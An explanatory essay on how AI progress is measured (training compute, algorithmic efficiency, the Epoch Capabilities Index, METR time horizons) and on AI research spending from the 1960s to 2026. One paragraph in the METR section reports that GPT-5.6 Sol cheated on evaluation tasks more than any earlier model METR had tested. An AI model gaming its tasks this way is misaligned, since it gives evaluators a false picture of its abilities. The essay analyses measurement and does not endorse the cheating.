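Much of this work starts from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which goes back to 1950, when Claude Shannon built Theseus, a mechanical mouse that could learn its way through a maze. For each model, Epoch tries to record the developer, country, publication date, task, hardware, training compute, training dataset size and number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Epoch includes a model if it improved on the best known result, was cited many times, was widely used or had clear historical importance. The database therefore describes leading systems and isn't a random sample of AI research.

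Training compute is the hardest column to fill, because developers often keep it secret. If they publish the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*, researchers can estimate compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *D* is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that a model is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

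If researchers know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by their actual speed and the training time. A thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of full speed, do about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The percentage of full speed is often a guess. When developers reveal neither, Epoch sometimes infers compute from how well the model performs. These estimates are reasonable for a chart of compute over time, but using them to measure how much performance a given amount of compute produces would be circular.

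Epoch grades its entries by how far off they might be, from about a factor of 3 for confident entries to about 30 for speculative ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 3 is about nine months of growth. An error of that size hardly affects a trend over decades but matters a lot when comparing two models from the same year.

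In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and by convention the compute count leaves out the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and used about 3% of its compute. In the data, that looks like a thirtyfold improvement in algorithms. Public compute figures are also scarce for post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

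### How fast the compute for a fixed performance falls

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, of which Ho was also first author. Its output measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a standard text. The team gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of the model and its dataset:

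loss = *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Extra parameters and data both reduce the loss, but with diminishing returns. The team assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data. A model with *N* parameters in year *Y* performs like one from the starting year *Y*₀ with *N* × *e*^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) parameters, and data follows the same formula with a different rate. Fitting this equation to all the models gives the two rates and the other constants.

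Because compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. If better algorithms double the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, effective compute grows by 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 of a doubling each month, so it doubles every eight months. Equivalently, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every eight months.

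The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, by the team's estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

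Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while compute grew about a millionfold. No comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Compute and algorithms also improved together throughout the period, so the fit can't separate their effects well. Forecasters have the same problem separating money from time. The equation also treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms on any given date. According to Ho's article, Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

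The choice of benchmark also matters, because a method might save a lot of compute on one benchmark and little on another, as Ho (2024) noted in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*.

Later estimates for training are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces loss with a score combined from many benchmarks and estimates progress of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It draws a line through the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them.

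Lines like this are often fitted to only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of inference, or running a finished model. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the most cost-effective models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looks at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can run them, and divides out the fall in hardware prices.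 This leaves a price decline of about threefold a year.

The rates behind that average vary widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the price of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Range |
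|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training compute | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Training compute including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Ho's best guess for all training compute | 10× | 2–50× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference price after removing hardware, 2024–2025 | About 3× | 1.5–6.8× on GPQA Diamond |

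The last range is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which puts the GPQA figure at 3.22. The paper gives that figure half the weight in a combined estimate and a sixth to each of three others. "Several-fold a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows for training. Ho says his own guess might change from day to day.

### A few inventions that work better at scale

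Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace a 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so combining published improvements this way will probably overstate the total.

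Experiments with models of different sizes gave a different result. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, had an advantage over the LSTM that grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extending both trends to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352. The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. It contributes a factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

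This still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, many small inventions or an error in the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the team extended the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter doesn't alter the conclusion that these two changes dominate, but the exact multipliers could easily change.

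If the finding holds, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm one compares against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. They calculate that the advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

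*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, uses this result to criticize the usual figures. It argues that three figures that seem to agree measure different things: the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*.

In his view, the eight-month figure mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage were ten times as large by 2025, the standard method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch.

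He suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, they run at 40% of full speed instead of the previous 60%, and its engineers get them back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms, but it is already included in the growth of compute. He accepts the inference figure and attributes it mainly to distillation. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

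The author says he is no expert and has never trained a language model, and his argument about Amodei is largely guesswork. His one check is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He attributes the 600-fold saving to factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose those factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

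His point about the eight-month figure is much stronger, and Ho largely agrees with it. In his article later that month, Ho called almost all existing estimates misleading. He also attributes more of the progress to data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, yet progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, a million times as efficient. Companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, and scale alone doesn't easily explain why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

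A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by "algorithmic progress" may therefore be counting some of the compute twice. These estimates were also not designed to measure how much progress comes from additional research effort.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The model predicts the score of an AI system *m* on a benchmark *b* as

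score = *σ*(*α*_*b* × (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. On a very easy or very hard benchmark, the two models would score nearly the same.

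Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of system and benchmark, but enough systems were tested on both old and new benchmarks to link the two. To keep these links strong, the team excluded systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the best capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

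The ECI converts these units into larger numbers. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 the previous November, so the best score rose by about 12 points in ten months, or roughly one point every 25 days. Only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-6 Astra's score is 8% higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but that doesn't mean the model is 8% more capable.

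Small differences in score don't mean much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, so a two-point lead could easily be noise.

The same page reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues had found the same acceleration with their original scale. When they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. METR's data show a similar acceleration starting in October 2024, which makes a false detection less likely here, though the two series include many of the same models.

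The scale also gave them their sixfold figure for algorithmic progress. They assumed that capability depends on training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *b* rises as algorithms improve. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models in one generation share the same algorithms and data. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on which LLaMA generation supplies *k*. LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and there are only four models in each.

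Combining benchmarks doesn't make them more realistic. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about double the weight. They also think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems have done well on them yet.

### METR's time horizon

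People can't tell from a score of 166 what a model can do, so METR measures capability in time, a unit they already understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The model is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

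METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs the model about six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

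GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take experts that long. Its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on around a third and always fails on another third.

METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. By October 2026, the estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, and the score's rise of 0.55 units a year converts to 7.6-fold annual growth in the horizon. The two growth rates agree partly because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion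 to METR's data.

The measure is less reliable for the strongest models. METR counts 31 tasks in its suite of 228 that take eight hours or more. It had timed humans on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In spring 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview got a horizon of about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now labels anything above 16 hours unreliable. The page's last logged update was on 8 May 2026, so the trend leaves out the models at the top of the ECI.

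Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. R&D World reported that METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.

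METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The humans come to each task without background knowledge, so their times resemble those of a new hire and are probably longer than an experienced employee would need. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for recent models. At the current rate of doubling, a factor of two is about four months of progress, so the trend over several years is much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

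### Where progress is uneven

A common scale averages over differences between subfields. Epoch also publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led mathematics with a record score of 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167.

AI has improved especially fast at mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, with the hardest in its fourth tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% later that year. Part of this speed comes from the S-shaped curve, because scores change fastest in the middle of the range.

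Some of the unevenness reflects what companies choose to work on. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with their model's predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second dimension in nearly the same data, which he called "Claudiness". It separates strong programming from strong vision and mathematics.

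Subfields also differ in how much of their progress came from spending more on each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond to higher inference spending. The share was much smaller for competition mathematics and programming, possibly because extra training improved those abilities without making the models more expensive to run.

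The largest gaps between domains are in tasks that involve seeing and moving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time horizon to other kinds of task, such as self-driving, using less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends across domains but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. If both horizons double every 129 days, that gap is about two years of progress. Physical tasks lag further, and METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

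## How much has been spent on AI research in each decade since the 1960s?

Nobody seems to have published a worldwide total for any decade. The figures that exist cover different parts of the field in different decades. The best early series covers only 1984 to 1988, when US federal agencies spent about $1 billion on AI research, or $2.9 billion in 2024 prices. OpenAI alone spent that much on research and development about every eight weeks in 2025.

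Most of the figures before 2000 come from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. The figure for 2011 is from Muehlhauser and Sinick's study for MIRI. For the 2020s, Acquisition Talk (2019), a blog on defence purchasing, repeats an estimate of the Pentagon's AI budget. The numbers from OpenAI's audited accounts were published in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The conversions to 2024 dollars use the US consumer price index.

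| Decade | Money of the time | 2024 dollars | What it covers | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | About $0.8m a year | About $8m a year | AI's share of one large project at MIT | National Research Council | Fair for MIT, but no national figure |
| 1970s | $3m a year for five years from 1971 | $104m in all | One defence programme on speech | National Research Council | Good for the programme, but no national figure |
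| 1980s | $1.05bn in 1984–88 | $2.9bn | All US federal agencies | National Research Council | Fair, but probably includes a lot of computer hardware |
| 1990s | $60m in 1995 | $124m | One defence programme, only partly AI | National Research Council | Low |
| 2000s | – | – | – | – | No figure for AI alone |
| 2010s | $56m in 2011 | $79m | One National Science Foundation programme | Muehlhauser and Sinick | Very low, since it is a guess |
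| 2020s | Just over $4bn for fiscal 2020 | About $5bn | US Defense Department request | Acquisition Talk | Low |
| 2020s | $27.0bn in 2024–25 | $26.5bn | OpenAI's research and development | Zitron | High for OpenAI, but omits every other company |

These rows don't form a trend because they differ in scope. Spending appears to fall from about $209 million a year in the 1980s to $60 million in 1995 only because the first figure covers the whole federal government and the second covers a single programme.

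### Small grants and borrowed programmers

AI research started on very little money, and few of the early budgets were labeled as AI. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500, about $88,000 in 2024 prices, for the Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field. According to the National Research Council, the grant mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses. Companies were to pay the researchers they sent, so the grant didn't cover the workshop's full cost.

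Two years later, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set up an AI project at MIT by spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's mathematics students. At Carnegie Tech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell did their early AI work in a business school, mostly with Air Force and Navy money, as part of a wider study of decision-making. A search for AI in 1950s budgets would miss nearly all of this work.

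The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. DARPA then provided most US support for AI until the 1990s. Much of the money was part of larger programmes. For example, Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI.

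ARPA had three other main AI centres, at Carnegie Tech, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). If each had received as much as MIT's AI researchers, the four together would have cost about $3 million a year, or $31 million in 2024 prices. This is only a rough guide to the scale, as there is no particular reason to think the centres received equal amounts. ARPA also counted computer graphics and some work on how people communicate with machines as AI at the time.

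Industry spending is even harder to estimate. Researchers at IBM and Bell Laboratories did some of the earliest work, but around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI. IBM continued some work on chess and draughts programs, but the cost is unknown.

### Were there really deep cuts in the 1970s?

In the United States, government funding for AI in the 1970s seems to have changed purpose more than it shrank, although people often describe the decade as an "AI winter" in which disappointed governments withdrew their money.

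In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of direct use to the military. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of DARPA's computing office that year, gave AI its own budget line. Researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. However, the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon (formerly Carnegie Tech) did not fall much.

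In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, wrote a very sceptical survey of the field for Britain's national science research council. Britain then cut funding, leaving substantial AI research at only a few universities. In the United States, the report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and DARPA then moved funds out of robotics and towards research with a defined military mission. This hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robotics. A researcher there would have had good reason to speak of a winter, even if DARPA's total AI spending hardly changed. Determining whether overall funding fell would require yearly totals for both countries.

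DARPA did make one clear cut, to its Speech Understanding Research programme. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and intended to continue for another five. His advisers set the goal of a system that would recognise 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. HARPY, from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA cancelled the second five years, which would have cost another $15 million at the same rate. When it resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it agreed the tests with researchers beforehand.

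### The boom of the 1980s

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. The goals were a pilot's assistant for the Air Force, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. The National Research Council reprints yearly figures for federal AI funding from a 1992 compilation by Goldstein, both with and without this programme, so the difference between them is the programme's share.

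| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Everything else | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Total in 2024 dollars | 319 | 458 | 721 | 710 | 727 |

Funding rose 2.6-fold in four years, but almost all of the increase came in the first two. Adjusted for inflation, funding was flat from 1986. DARPA supplied about two-thirds of the total in 1988.

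The series probably overstates spending on AI research. Strategic Computing also paid for parallel computers, networks and facilities for making microchips. The table gives it an average of $87 million a year, close to the $100 million a year that DARPA had planned for the entire programme. That suggests the compilation counts nearly all of the programme as AI. Under a strict definition, federal spending on AI research over the five years would be between $611 million and $1.05 billion.

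The split between basic and applied research is also doubtful. Applied research made up 69% of the total in 1988, but only 46% excluding Strategic Computing, which DARPA budgeted as an applied programme. The National Research Council warns that such categories are "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence".

The other famous public programme of the decade was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 to build computers for AI based on formal logic. It cost the Japanese government somewhat more than ¥50 billion over about ten years, or roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Much of that went on designing new computers, so the total, like the American figure, includes more than AI research.

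Corporate spending is the largest gap in the data for the 1980s. Many companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and Strategic Computing drew a great deal of industry money and venture capital into AI. Start-ups sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main AI programming language, until cheaper workstations ruined the business. The closest figure to a total is a 1997 estimate that the North American market for expert systems was about $250 million a year and made up 70% of the commercial AI market, which implies a commercial AI market of about $360 million a year.

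Those figures are sales, though, which can be far above or below companies' research spending. A firm that built an expert system for its own use might have spent a lot without selling anything.

### The gap after 1990

DARPA spread its AI money over several programmes in the 1990s, each with its own application. Intelligent Systems and Software, the programme in the decade table, also paid for general software development and manufacturing automation. DARPA kept some basic AI research in its information sciences budget, which fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, or by about 45% after inflation. That budget also covered microelectronics, so the total doesn't show whether AI funding fell.

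The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, has a longer series for its division of Information and Intelligent Systems. Muehlhauser and Sinick report that the division's budget grew by 530% between 1996 and 2011, to $169 million. That implies a 1996 budget of about $27 million and growth of 13% a year. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) gives growth of only about 9% a year over two decades. Both figures can be right if the budget barely rose after 2011.

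The division funds AI along with two other areas, and the split among them may have changed. Because its budget for the 2000s doesn't show how much went to AI, the decade table has no figure for that decade.

### MIRI's attempt to size the field

Because spending data was lacking, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) instead estimated AI's share of computer science. They took most of their counts from Microsoft Academic Search, a database that sorted publications by subject. The database listed AI separately from machine learning, computer vision, and language and speech, so they calculated many of the shares twice.

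| Measure | AI alone as a share of computer science | With the three related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 10% | 20% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |
| Turing Awards, computing's best-known prize | 13% | – |
| NSF computing funds, 2011 | 9% | – |

Muehlhauser and Sinick settled on about 10%. Using a ratio was sensible because some errors cancel. If a database misses a third of the papers in both AI and computer science, both counts are wrong but the ratio is still right. The method fails when a database treats the two fields differently, which may have happened with organisations. Muehlhauser and Sinick called that result a puzzle and gave it little weight. The 192% probably arises because a university active in all four subjects is counted four times.

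Almost everyone now counts machine learning as part of AI, so 20% is a better estimate for publications than 10%. This doubling comes entirely from the change in definition.

Even counting prizes requires a judgement about what AI is. The study reports six Turing Awards for AI out of 46, but its footnote lists seven. The total is six if one excludes Robin Milner's award, which the footnote credits to machine-assisted proof.

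The $56 million estimate is less well supported than the 10% estimate. NSF had $636 million for computer science in 2011, of which $169 million went to the Information and Intelligent Systems division. Of that division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence was the closest to AI. Muehlhauser and Sinick didn't have a budget figure for it, so they assumed that each programme got a third of the division's money, or about $56 million. Counting a second programme as AI would have raised AI's share of NSF's computer science funding to 18%, and counting the whole division would have raised it to 27%.

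They were open about this, but the figure soon appeared without its caveats. *Where We're At*, a Future of Life Institute presentation, lists "approx $56M funding from NSF in 2011" without mentioning Robust Intelligence or the division by three, though it adds that most funding comes from private companies and is hard to tally.

The study did not investigate most of the funding. Muehlhauser and Sinick name DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, Microsoft, Google and IBM as major funders of computer science that they did not look into, and they did not examine any funding outside the United States. Since DARPA had been the main American funder of AI for decades, the $56 million could be a small part of even the public total.

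Muehlhauser and Sinick also found no reliable count of AI researchers. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had a little over 1,000 members, while Microsoft Academic Search listed 260,000 AI authors. The first figure leaves out everyone who didn't join, and the second appears to include anyone who ever wrote an AI paper. They declined to estimate how fast the number of AI researchers had grown. As a very weak substitute, they offered the growth in researchers of all kinds in rich countries, about 3.3% a year.

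### What company accounts show now

Companies now publish or leak much better spending figures than those available for earlier decades. OpenAI's accounts list research and development separately from the cost of running its products, which is the most important distinction for estimating research spending.

| OpenAI's expenses, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
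| Cost of revenue (mainly running products) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 |

Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified the documents, and *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the newspaper's total as the same $34 billion. Research spending grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, though its share of all expenses fell from 63% to 56%.

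The accounts also help estimate the ratio of hardware to researchers that AI Impacts asked for in 2015. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, or 55% of its research budget. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. The remaining $8.6 billion covers everything else, including salaries and any computing from other suppliers, so the true share for computing may be higher.

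Anthropic's figures are less useful here because they combine computing for research with computing for customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) starts its series at $433 million in 2023 and puts growth at about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

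OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, 62% of it for research and development. If Anthropic spent the same share of its computing budget on research, that would be about $5.5 billion in the first half of 2026. The real figure was probably lower, because Anthropic was presumably using more of its capacity to serve customers. It earned $1.80 for each dollar it spent on computing in that period, while OpenAI earned about 76 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft.

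Epoch AI publishes its own breakdown of spending for three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The breakdown separates computing for research from other computing, and both from staff costs. For Anthropic, Epoch AI couldn't separate out staff costs. It also relied on reporting by The Information that included the company's projections for 2025, which are less reliable than accounts when spending quadruples in a year.

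The other large laboratories are part of much bigger companies. Google DeepMind may have had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, but the plausible range is 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip). Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products, or how Meta divides its own. OpenAI's $19 billion could therefore easily be less than half of what the leading companies spent on AI research in 2025.

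### Money that isn't research spending

Much larger sums appear in the news, and it would be a mistake to put them in the decade table.

AI Impacts put venture investment in AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, across 658 deals, with growth of around 50% a year. Start-ups may spend the money they raise years later, and on anything from research to advertising. Many of these start-ups were presumably applying existing methods commercially and did little AI research.

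Spending on data centre construction is larger still. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud companies would make nearly $700 billion of AI capital investments in 2026, some of it for capacity they will only use later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research and products combined.

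Commitments differ even more from actual spending. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in late 2026, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that only about half of the cost falls before the end of 2030. Government announcements can be misread in the same way. DARPA (2018) announced a $2 billion campaign for the next wave of AI, and the whole sum could be mistaken for 2018 spending.

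Losses are also a poor guide to research spending. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes the company had issued became more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating loss was $693 million.

Adding these categories together counts the same money several times. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a laboratory, which pays it all to a cloud company for research computing. The cloud company then spends the $10 billion on chips. The same $10 billion counts as venture investment, research spending, capital investment and chip sales. Adding the four gives $40 billion, but the laboratory did $10 billion of research.

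A consistent series has to measure spending at one point in this chain. The laboratory's research expenses are the best choice because they reflect what researchers used in a given year. They also don't assign the whole cost of a data centre to the year it was built when researchers will use it for many years. This matters a lot for estimating returns to research effort from the series.

### What counts as AI

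The National Research Council notes that many engineers who built intelligent systems with statistics or electrical engineering did not necessarily think of themselves as AI researchers. Some of their methods turned out to be among the most useful. For example, Dragon Systems' speech recognition program, the leading one of the late 1990s, relied on statistical techniques from outside AI. Funding for those techniques might be recorded in a statistics budget or somewhere else a historian of AI would not look.

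The council's sources seem to use different definitions of AI. One implies a North American AI market of about $360 million in the late 1990s, while another forecast a worldwide market of $4 billion by 2001 for speech recognition alone. Either the forecast assumed very rapid growth or the $360 million figure excludes most speech products.

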